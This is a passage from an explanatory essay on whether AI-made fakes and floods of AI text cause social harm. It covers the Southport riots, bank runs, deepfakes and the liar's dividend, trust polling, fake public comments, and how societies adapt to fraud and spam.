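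False or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so the figure includes repeat views and views from abroad. Many viewers may not have believed the claims. The committee also cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the false name, but that number comes from adding up the followers of accounts that mentioned it, whether or not those followers saw the post.

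The timing suggests that the false name alone did not keep the riots going. Police said on 30 July that it was wrong, and on 1 August a judge allowed the press to identify the suspect, Axel Rudakubana, who was born in Cardiff. Some of the worst violence came later, including an attack on a hotel in Rotherham on 4 August. Anger about immigration had been building for years, and police inspectors thought several events in 2023 and 2024 should have served as warnings, according to STV News' *No evidence of ‘two-tier policing’ in summer riots response, MPs say*. Witnesses also cautioned the science committee against blaming only social media.

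In Granovetter's terms, the false claim may have brought out people with low thresholds for rioting, and others then joined because a crowd already existed. Correcting the claim wouldn't send the later group home. The threshold model would also explain why a murder by one person could lead to violence in towns far from Southport, where residents could watch the first riots on their phones.

AI played a small part in the riots. The committee heard that AI-made content had reinforced the false claims, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, criticised the company for leaving up two hateful images of Muslims that were probably AI-made. But the central false claim consisted of a made-up name and a few words about religion and asylum, which anyone could have written without AI.

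French cities had some of their worst unrest in years in October 2026, when good AI video was cheap and easy to make. Lee and Summers found in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* that AI-made clips spread alongside old footage of unrelated events. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) exposed a viral picture that seemed to show two pensioners in their underwear after an attack by rioters. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that President Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-made images without saying which images he meant. These fakes purported to show riots that had already begun, so they can't have started the riots, but they may have made them look worse to people elsewhere.

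In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated as possible uses of AI between January 2025 and March 2026. The fact-checkers were certain that AI had been used in only 33. To judge whether each item could lead to harm, the researchers asked whether it was false in a way that mattered, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the means and motive to do harm.

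Only 46 of the 112 passed all three tests, and only two of those seemed capable of triggering or justifying unrest. Elon Musk shared one, a picture of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, and it received more than 1.7 million views. The other showed supposed British vigilantes slashing migrants' boats. Passing the tests means that harm was possible, but the researchers did not establish that either picture led to violence.

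An item's view count didn't reliably indicate how much harm it could cause. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential to cause specific harm. A fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage drew 1.8 million views, but most commenters recognized that it was fake.

### Bank runs

A rumour can destroy a sound bank because customers who expect others to withdraw their money have reason to withdraw their own first. Banks lend out most of the money they take in, so they can't repay everyone at once. Suppose that 100 people each deposit $1,000 with a bank, which keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out $80,000. The loans are good, but selling them in a hurry would bring in only $60,000. If 20 customers want their money back, the bank pays them in cash and the other 80 are safe. If all 100 want their money back, the bank can raise only $80,000, so the first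 80 in the queue are repaid in full and the last 20 get nothing.

A customer who expects the others to keep their money in the bank can safely do the same, while one who expects them to withdraw it should try to withdraw first. Either expectation comes true if enough customers share it, as the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in a 1983 model. Even a customer who knows that a rumour is false can rationally withdraw their money if they think other customers believe it.

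In June 2014, a week after Bulgaria's central bank had taken control of one large bank, anonymous messages warned that others were in danger. Customers of First Investment Bank withdrew 800 million lev, about €400 million, within hours. The government provided emergency funds and the bank survived. The rumour spread without AI, but it might not have caused a run if another bank had not just collapsed.

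Silicon Valley Bank's customers, by contrast, reacted to true news. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the American bank's bonds, and on 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Venture capitalists and company founders, who knew one another and followed the same people online, urged each other to withdraw their money. Depositors took out $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

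Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, studied how Twitter affected other banks during those days. Banks already heavily discussed on Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than the rest. The gap was 6.6 points in an earlier version of the study. The effect was strongest at banks vulnerable for ordinary financial reasons, and those banks also lost more deposits over the quarter. During the run, a burst of Twitter attention to a bank predicted falls in its share price over the following hours.

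Widely shared tweets made the danger worse, but negative ones did not. This fits the theory, since each customer is trying to predict what the others will do, and a post that everyone has seen is a good reason to expect a rush. The evidence has limits, however. Hourly data on withdrawals don't exist, as Cookson (2024) explained in a presentation, so the researchers had to use share prices for the hourly results. Banks with many customers on Twitter may also differ from other banks in ways that are hard to measure. Finally, the study concerns attention to tweets, regardless of whether they were true.

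Deposit insurance limits the danger by giving most customers no reason to join a run. If insurance covered 80 of the 100 customers in the example and they stayed, the bank would have enough cash to pay the other 20 even if they all left. American insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, far more than most households have on deposit. But about 94% of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the limit, because many of its customers were companies. Albania's pyramid schemes, whose collapse brought down a government, had no insurance.

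Deposit insurance prevents runs only if people know about it and believe it will pay promptly. A family with rent due on Friday may not want to wait even a few days for its money, and a forger could spread a fake announcement that the insurance fund had run out of money. Governments have other defences, though. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the American authorities guaranteed even its uninsured deposits and offered emergency loans to other banks. Two more large banks, Signature and First Republic, failed that spring. The first estimates of the insurance fund's losses on all three totalled about $35 billion, well below the $100 billion threshold, although shareholders also lost a great deal.

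Researchers have tested AI-made bank rumours only by asking people what they would do. Say No to Disinfo, a British research company, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed such rumours to 500 people in Britain. A third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said somewhat likely. The two firms projected that £10 of online advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits, according to Tech Monitor.

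That projection is hard to believe. It assumes that people would do what they say in a survey, and that they would pay as much attention to an advertisement in their feed as to one a researcher showed them. If £10 of advertising could move £1 million out of a bank, £10 could presumably move £1 million into one, and banks would have little reason to compete on interest rates. The test does show that some people find AI-made rumours plausible at first sight. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed the finding as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because no run had occurred (OECD, 2025).

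### What AI could add

False or misleading claims did serious damage when they drew on a real event, they reached people who could act on them, and few safeguards were in place.

| Case | Real event behind the claims | Who acted | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoa, 2018–19 | Two deaths after a botched vaccination | Parents who avoided the vaccine | Widespread immunity to measles |
| Myanmar, 2017 | Attacks by insurgents | The army | Any authority able to restrain the army |
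| England, 2024 | Three murders | Rioters in many towns | Early, reliable facts about the suspect |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Heavy losses on bonds | Companies with large deposits | Insurance on most of the money |

AI doesn't supply anything listed in the last two columns. For example, it can't give a propagandist an army or take away a saver's deposit insurance. It can help a claim reach more people, but the claims in all four cases spread widely without it.

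It can, however, fake the event itself. The Birmingham picture faked an attack on a hospital. In December 2025, an AI video about a made-up coup in France fooled an African leader into contacting Macron. Faking an event is riskier for the forger than exaggerating a real one, because the hospital or the supposedly arrested president can say that nothing happened.

More fakes could also lead to more disasters because each one is another chance for something to go wrong. If each fake independently had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a riot, 1,000 fakes would have about a 0.1% chance of starting at least one, and 100,000 would have a chance of nearly 10%. This is the best argument that the number of small misuses matters even when almost all of them fail.

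But the chances aren't independent. In a calm week nearly every fake will fail, while after an event like the Southport murders a single crude rumour may be enough to start a riot, and a thousand more would add little. If such shocks are rarer than rumours, making rumours easier to produce won't cause many more riots. It might cause some, because people who have seen months of fakes about the same enemy could turn violent after a smaller shock. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think that repeated exposure can change attitudes in this way, but they note that few studies have followed people for long enough to show it.

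AI is most likely to make a difference in the first hours after a shock, when people want to know what happened and the authorities haven't told them. A fake recording of a police chief confirming the false name given for the Southport attacker might have convinced people who doubted a stranger's post. The police could have denied it within minutes, because they would have known at once that it was fake. They had more trouble with the rumour that the attacker was a Muslim, because they decided not to release what they knew about his religious background.

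## Can fakes and floods of AI text wear down trust and public institutions?

A police denial can stop a rumour, and a recording can settle an argument, only if people believe them. Some researchers fear that fakes will weaken this trust until true evidence no longer persuades anyone. AI also creates a different problem for public bodies, which have to read what people send them, because it lets people produce long, plausible letters with almost no effort.

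### Recordings as a check on liars

The philosopher Rini (2020) argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the main danger of deepfakes is that people will stop believing real recordings. She starts by noting that we learn a lot by taking other people's word for things. Doing so is mostly reasonable, because anyone who keeps passing on falsehoods gets a reputation as a liar or a fool.

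Recordings help keep people honest. They expose lies, as when President Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up until a tape revealed him ordering the CIA to obstruct the FBI. He resigned within weeks. Recordings also discourage lying, since anyone who describes a public event knows that a stranger's phone may have recorded it. Rini thinks this deterrent matters more.

A recording can settle a disagreement between witnesses only if it is better evidence than their word. Rini compares a painting of a Sicilian temple with a photograph, which revealed that the painter had shifted the temple to improve the view. If anyone can forge a recording, recordings become more like the painting, and we can trust them only as far as we trust whoever made them. When two witnesses disagree, a video would then add a third account without settling which is right.

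Rini expects the damage to come from public disputes over whether recordings are real. Suppose a tape emerges late in a campaign and the candidate calls it a fake. Even if most voters eventually accept that the tape is real, they have learned that someone can plausibly dispute a convincing recording, and they may doubt the next one. After enough of these disputes, people would have less reason to fear being caught on tape and might lie more freely.

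Rini acknowledges that photo-editing software had been common for decades without causing such a collapse, but she answers that video feels more like direct experience than a still picture does. Someone who distrusts one recording can also normally ask for another, but a forger with the right AI software can fake that one too.

### Trust in pictures before AI

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that trust in recordings has always depended on social practices. We rely on a thermometer because people designed, tested and maintained it properly. Similarly, we rely on a news photograph because photographers and editors follow rules, and their profession punishes those who break them. Some people have always broken the rules, for instance by putting false captions on old footage. On this view, deepfakes make recordings less reliable without turning them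 into a different kind of evidence.

He finds many precedents in the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, the Parisian photographer Eugène Appert faked scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, posing actors and replacing their heads with those of real Communards. Filmmakers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War.

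Newspapers also routinely altered photographs. But by the late 1890s, journalists had begun to build their professional identity around accuracy, and "fake" had changed from a neutral name for a technique into an insult. Press photographers later adopted the same standard, which made faked news pictures rarer even though cameras could still be used to deceive.

That recovery took decades, and it depended on newspapers being able to fire forgers, whereas an anonymous account that posts a fake riot has no job to lose. Habgood-Coote also took some comfort from how crude and laborious deepfakes were in 2022, which is no longer true. But his main argument doesn't depend on the quality of fakes. When the false picture of the Lancaster bridge appeared, Network Rail's staff could inspect the bridge instead of analysing the image.

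Both philosophers expect viewers to care more about where a recording came from. Rini thinks this would ruin recordings as an independent check, while Habgood-Coote suggests that different sources could check one another. Such cross-checking works well for a street protest, which dozens of strangers may film from different angles, but less well for a private conversation with a single recording. Fakes may therefore do the most damage to whistle-blowers and victims of abuse.

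### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to a related danger, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. They expected more people to try this as the public learned how convincing fakes could be.

The excuse has often failed. In 2018 a reporter released a recording of Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese official whom she had accused of sexual harassment. According to Rini, Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he only heard his own voice "through my own body". The public didn't believe him, and he resigned. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the company's self-driving software might be deepfakes. The judge was unimpressed and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about them under oath.

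Doubts about a video that was probably genuine helped cause a more serious crisis in Gabon. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some of his opponents thought he was dead and called the video a deepfake, and the accusation contributed to a failed coup. His long absence had already given people reason to be suspicious, so the idea of deepfakes was at most part of the cause.

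Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether calling a real scandal fake helps a politician. In five experiments in 2021 and 2022, 15,287 American adults read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The comparison group saw no reply.

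| The politician's claim | Gain in support after a written report | Gain in support after a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | 0.17 standard deviations | None detected in either test |
| Opponents are behind the story | 0.21 standard deviations | None detected in February 2021, 0.14 in November 2022 |

These effects are small to medium by the standards of political psychology, but they came from a single short statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of the people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. Even people from the opposing party became less critical of the politician after seeing the false claim.

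Video was much harder to explain away. The excuse helped only once, just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger than usual. People were also more familiar with deepfakes by then, with the share who had never heard of them down from 22% in the first video experiment to 8% in the second. Both experiments took place before realistic AI video was cheap, so they may underestimate how well the excuse would work in 2026.

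Another of the five experiments gives a clue to how much of the dividend depends on fakes, because it compared a claim of misinformation with both an apology and a plain denial. The claim of misinformation did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be chance. Politicians may therefore gain little more from mentioning fakes than from a plain false denial. But Schiff and colleagues note that the spread of misinformation may have made plain denials more believable too.

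A smaller experiment found a large effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and told them of an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

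This conflicts less with the American results than it seems to, because an apology for being drunk at work is a confession, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Estimates by Grohmann and colleagues imply that about a sixth of the gap came from people doubting the video. Still, many viewers were unsure whether a genuine video had been manipulated, even after one of the politicians had apologised. They rated it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided".

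Neither team found that a single false claim of fakery lowered trust in the media, with one exception. Schiff and colleagues found that trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after such a claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. One statement from one politician is a weak test of Rini's fear, which concerns many disputes over several years.

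### A quiz for newspaper readers

Fakes that reduce trust in all sources can also make a reliable source more useful compared with the rest. Suppose a rumour account is right 60% of the time and a good newspaper 95%. If fakes reduce these figures to 45% and 90%, readers have reason to trust both less, but the newspaper's lead has grown from 35 points to 45, so they should favour it more strongly over the rumour account.

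Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two short picture quizzes. In one, readers had to pick the AI-made picture in each of three pairs. In the other, they had to name the countries where similar pictures had been taken, which gave them no reason to think about fakes.

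Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Afterwards they were about 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation than the other group. They also trusted every news source and platform in the survey less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. But the fall was tiny. Trust in the newspaper went from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 3.

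The same readers' daily visits to the newspaper then rose by about 2.5% relative to the other group in the first few days, but this effect faded within weeks. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group. Campante and colleagues conclude that AI misinformation need not cause trust to collapse, and may even help news organisations that can keep up with it.

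This is encouraging for good newspapers, but about 94% of the participants already subscribed to one. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits. Someone who has no trusted newspaper might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news altogether. The experiment measured what people read but didn't test whether they got better at telling true stories from false ones.

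The effect on trust may not last either. A smaller follow-up in February 2026, with a different sample, found no remaining difference in trust or concern. But people keep seeing reminders of fakes in daily life, and we can't tell from one quiz what hundreds of reminders would do.

### Has trust fallen faster since 2022?

American trust in the news media has not fallen faster since chatbots and image generators became widely available in 2022, as it might have if AI fakes were wearing down trust on a large scale. In Gallup's annual survey, the share of adults with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 45% in 2018 to 34% in 2022. It reached a record low of 28% in 2025, then recovered to about a third in 2026 (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*).

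Trust therefore fell by 11 points in the four years before the AI boom and by about one point in the four years after it. This comparison depends on the starting year, because trust was only 32% in 2016 and then rose under the first Trump administration. Over a longer period, trust has clearly declined, and most of the decline came before generative AI. Fischer (2026) reports in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* that the highest figure since 1997 was 55%, in 1998 and 1999.

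Party politics explains recent changes in trust better than AI does. Republicans' trust rose from 8% to 22% between 2025 and 2026, while AI fakes were becoming better and more common. Democrats' trust was 76% in 2018 and 50% in 2026. Supporters of both parties live with the same technology, so if AI were the main influence, their trust would probably have moved more similarly.

Another Gallup question had gloomier results, with confidence in television news and newspapers at record lows in June 2026, according to *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026), an article on a conservative site that criticises the mainstream media. This question asks about particular kinds of news instead of the media as a whole, and Gallup counts people with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence, which is probably a higher bar than "a fair amount" of trust.

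Trust hasn't collapsed internationally either. In the Reuters Institute's yearly surveys of nearly 50 countries and territories, the share of people who trust most news most of the time fell from 44% in 2021 to 42% in 2022 and 40% in 2023, where it stayed through 2025.

Americans' trust in the federal government moved up and down between 2022 and 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 20% trusted it most or all of the time in 2022, 16% in 2023, 22% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. The figure was about 73% in the late 1950s, and most of the fall since then came during the Vietnam War and Watergate.

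These figures count against a large, sudden effect of AI, but they can't rule out a small one. Trust might have recovered further without fakes. A change as small as the one in the German experiment would not show up in a national poll, where the margin of error is usually several percentage points.

### Does alarm do some of the damage?

Warnings about fakes can reduce people's trust, as can the fakes themselves. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of training people to recognise AI-made disinformation, cites research finding that people encounter misinformation less often than is commonly assumed, while public concern about it is relatively high. It suggests that AI could increase this concern and so harm political participation and trust in democratic institutions.

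The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment supports part of this claim. The newspaper showed its readers how hard AI pictures are to spot, which slightly lowered their trust even though nobody had deceived them with a false story. Warnings can also help liars, because a politician who calls a real video fake needs an audience that knows such fakes exist.

If Simon and Altay are right that AI had little effect on recent elections, exaggerated warnings may have done more harm than the fakes. But the German readers also turned to a better source after the warning. Not warning people would do harm too, since someone who has never heard of voice cloning is easier to scam. A warning is more useful if it also tells people what they can still rely on, such as a second source or a call to a known number.

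### When writing costs nothing

Many institutions must read whatever the public sends them. They could cope partly because writing a serious letter took time, which limited how many arrived. Suppose an office can read 200 letters a day and receives 150. If AI raises the number to 400, the unread pile grows by 200 letters a day. The office then has to hire more readers, read less carefully or make letters harder to send.

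Cheap software could flood a public consultation with fake comments before generative AI arrived. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many under real people's names without their consent. One college student had used a program to submit 7.7 million comments opposing repeal under invented names.

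The FCC repealed the rule anyway. It said it had considered the legal arguments and had not counted comments as votes, so the fakes may not have changed its decision. But people who had written sincerely had little reason to think anyone at the FCC had read their comments. New York later fined several of the companies that supplied fake comments.

The FCC fakes were often easy to spot because so many reused the same phrases, a weakness that AI removes. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal. People he tested did no better than guessing at telling them from human comments. Weiss then told the officials what he had done so that they could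 discard his comments.

In 2025 a regional air-quality agency in southern California received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that they came through an advocacy platform that uses AI. Agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they hadn't written the messages. The agency's board rejected the plan 7 to 5. Nobody has established whether the comments changed the result, or how many of the supposed senders had knowingly taken part. Detecting AI text would not have shown who took part knowingly, because people can legitimately use AI to express their own opinions.

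### Courts and bug reports

Courts have more protection because filing a lawsuit usually costs money and judges can punish the people who file. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 700 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI. In one English case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

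Most of these were careless errors, not deliberate misuses, and 700 is a small number beside the hundreds of thousands of civil cases that American federal courts alone receive each year. But the database includes only errors that someone caught, and each invented case wastes the time of the judge and opposing lawyers who have to look for it. Courts have responded with fines and referrals to professional regulators, and some judges require lawyers to disclose or check their use of AI. Stricter rules may also deter people who can't afford a lawyer and use AI to present a genuine claim.

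Volunteers who maintain free software have fewer defences. From 2019, the maintainers of Curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. AI made it easy for people seeking a reward to write long, technical and completely wrong reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated in 2025 that about a fifth of the reports were AI-made rubbish. Only about one in 20 reports that year described a real flaw, compared with more than one in seven in earlier years.

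Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Within months Stenberg wrote that the rubbish reports had largely stopped, but that the project was now receiving more good ones, many describing flaws that people had found with AI. These also burdened the volunteers, but they led to repairs that made the software safer. A flood of text can therefore overload an institution even when nobody is misusing AI, though some of the extra work may be worth doing.

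### Erosion or adjustment?

Falling trust is harmful only if people stop believing things they should believe. Suppose they believe 80% of true videos and 60% of fakes. If experience lowers these figures to 75% and 35%, they have become much better at telling the two apart, which is adjustment. If the figures fall to 50% and 40%, they have become worse at it, which is erosion. A survey that measured only how much people trust videos would show a decline in both cases.

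Researchers could distinguish the two by regularly testing the same people on true and false material from current news. They could also track whether genuine recordings still have consequences. If officials keep their jobs by calling incriminating recordings deepfakes, and independent experts later confirm the recordings are genuine, Rini's fear is coming true. Fukuda's resignation is one case against it, but it dates from 2018. Popular AI argues that people could not check President Macron's vague complaint about AI images of the French riots in October 2026, because there was real violence and fabricated pictures were circulating too. A record of such claims, and of how many turned out to be false, would be more informative than another general poll on trust.

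An overloaded institution should be judged by whether genuine messages still get through. Curl met that standard, at least at first, because useful reports kept arriving after the rewards ended. Public consultations are harder to judge. An agency can clear its backlog by ignoring anything that resembles a mass campaign, but it may then miss sincere letters written with a template or a chatbot. To check, it could contact a random sample of the named senders after each consultation, ask whether they wrote or approved the message, and publish the results.

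## Does society adapt fast enough to keep the damage limited?

The maintainers of Curl got rid of most of their worthless reports by changing one rule, and critics of the catastrophe argument expect other institutions to respond similarly. A bank that loses money to a new scam every month can see the losses, has good reason to stop them, and survives each one long enough to learn from it. Its losses should rise until better defences are worth the cost, then level off. On this view, small harms are among the least likely to end in catastrophe, because a society gets thousands of warnings before the total becomes dangerous, whereas an engineered pandemic might come without any.

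The reply applies only to harms that people notice, and only if their defences improve as fast as the attacks do.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They compare it to preparing for a hotter climate rather than cutting emissions. Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, so they expect more and more people to have capable models that no developer or government controls.

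The paper's main example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, and the state can threaten offenders with punishment. Defence makes the emails less likely to work once they arrive. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. For instance, the company could plant false documents among the real ones so that buyers of the stolen files can't rely on them.

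None of these measures has to be very good by itself. Suppose criminals would make 1,000 attempts. If avoidance prevents half of them, defence stops 90% of the rest, and remedy undoes half the damage from those that succeed, the company suffers the same damage as it would from 25 successful attacks with no remedy.

Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a way to generate ideas and don't claim that any particular measure works. They also explain that adaptation may fail because a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check the results. Decades passed between the discovery that smoking kills and serious measures to reduce it, and AI's role in a harm is often harder to trace than smoking's. Fraud victims can see their losses on a bank statement, but no similar record shows people that they trust genuine recordings less than they should. The argument that visible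 harms provoke defences is therefore much stronger for fraud than for the erosion of trust.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make a detailed case for relying on this kind of defence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that when someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, only that person knows whether it is for marketing or for fraud. A developer who made the model refuse such requests would block many honest users too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and operating systems that limit what an intruder can do. Engineers spent decades developing these against human criminals, and most of them work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

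Narayanan and Kapoor call the broader strategy resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage. It includes early warning systems, rewards for people who report security flaws, and support for a free press. They favour these measures partly because the measures would help even if predictions about AI prove wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize resilience but still take accumulated harm seriously. They list the erosion of trust, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding among the risks that deserve more attention than a superintelligent machine. Comparing their concerns with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, they write that such risks are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious". Kasirzadeh's scenario depends heavily on attackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about companies pursuing ordinary commercial interests.

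Their position therefore contradicts Kasirzadeh's only about the very worst outcome, since harm can be catastrophic by most definitions without threatening humanity's survival. They give little argument for "unlikely" beyond the record of earlier technological change, such as the Industrial Revolution, which caused enormous upheaval without ending civilisation. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual.

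In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can move faster than their victims. A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can start using it the same day. They also concede that adapting to the internet was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading online shops and search engines. They argue that governments have so far invested too little in resilience because it needs money, laws and cooperation among many agencies. They believe that societies can adapt to AI misuse, but they don't expect it to happen by itself.

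### How fast defences have to improve

The losses that Americans report to the FBI have grown by an average of about 27% a year since 2022. If they would keep growing at that rate with present defences, new defences would have to prevent about 21% of next year's expected losses (1 − 1/1.27) to hold them at this year's level.

| Share of each year's losses that new defences stop | Yearly change in losses | Losses after 5 years, starting from 100 | After 10 years |
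|---|---|---|---|
| None | +27% | 330 | 1,092 |
| 10% | +14% | 195 | 381 |
| 21% | None | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | −11% | 56 | 31 |

Defenders have to achieve the 21% cut again every year, so after five years they would need to stop 70% of the losses that today's defences would have let through, and after ten years 91%. If defences don't improve for three years and defenders then start making the necessary cut each year, losses will level off at about twice the original amount.

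Attackers also adapt. If scammers find a way round half of what each new defence stops, the defence has to stop 43% of losses at first to reduce them by a lasting 21%.

Even when losses stay level, the cost of defence may keep rising. If a bank holds its fraud losses at $10 million by adding $5 million to its security budget every year, the total cost still rises, and its customers will probably pay for the extra security through higher fees.

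Defenders may also become weaker as harm grows. Suppose a police fraud team can investigate 1,000 cases a year and currently receives exactly that many. If cases grow by 27% a year and the team's budget stays the same, the team can investigate 79% of them next year and only 30% after five years. Criminals would have less reason to fear arrest. In the model, this would reduce *s* at a time when defenders need it to be larger.

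### Spam

Email spam is a useful precedent because it consists of vast numbers of small misuses by people most victims never identify. Spam could have made email useless, but according to *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, providers block most of it before it even reaches the junk folder. The security company Kaspersky reports that spam fell from about 80% of all email in 2011 to just under half in 2024.

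Users' reports taught spam filters what to block, and spammers changed their methods in response. Spamming grew from independent operators running their own online shops into an industry in which merchants, senders and the people controlling hijacked computers had specialised roles, according to the abstract reproduced in *The Economics of Spam by Rao and Reiley* (2012). This specialisation also gave defenders a few large targets. When one big spammer went offline in 2009, the world's email traffic fell by a third.

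Containing spam was expensive. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost roughly $100 for every dollar they earned. Hern (2012) reported in *The economics of spam* that the costs included time spent deleting messages, genuine messages lost in junk folders, and more than five times the server capacity email would otherwise have needed.

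Spam cost the United States almost $20 billion a year. Over five years that is nearly $100 billion, which is about the Delphi panel's threshold for a financial catastrophe over the same period. Yet email survived, and few people would describe those years as a disaster. Spam supports the claim that societies adapt, but it also shows that the total harm can still be enormous after they do.

Other online crime follows a similar pattern. In a presentation on two large studies of its costs, Clayton (2020) put losses per person at about 10 cents for purely online crimes and tens of dollars for older frauds that had moved online, while defence cost about $100. The second study, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, reached much the same result seven years after the first. It reported that payment fraud had doubled in the meantime but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Defences had roughly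 kept pace with the growth of online commerce, without reducing the amount stolen.

### Banks, phone calls and labels

Banks look for unusual payments, such as a large transfer to a new account in the middle of the night, and block or delay them. British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about 67% of what criminals attempted, according to UK Finance, the industry's trade body. Britain's total fraud losses stayed at about £1.17 billion that year, while the losses Americans reported to the FBI rose by a third. The British figures suggest that losses can level off even after AI became widely available, although Britain's losses rose by 3% in the first half of 2025.

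If attempts grew by 27% a year, a system that stops 67% of them would have to stop 74% the next year and about 97% after ten years to keep losses level. Spam filters already do better than that. But discarding a suspicious email does little harm, while wrongly blocking a bank payment may make someone lose the house they were buying. Banks also find it harder to stop scams in which customers send the money themselves, because the payment comes from the right person on the right device. British losses to those scams rose by 12% in the first half of 2025. New legal duties on banks may change what they are willing to block.

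Phone companies have had less success. American carriers began verifying callers' numbers on a large scale in 2021. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimates that people received about 50 billion automated calls that year and about 53 billion in 2024. Many of these were legitimate, such as reminders of medical appointments, so the figures are a poor measure of fraud, but they don't suggest that verification drove the callers away. Verification can expose a forged number, like the one that seemed to belong to Brightwell's daughter, but it can't show whether the voice is real.

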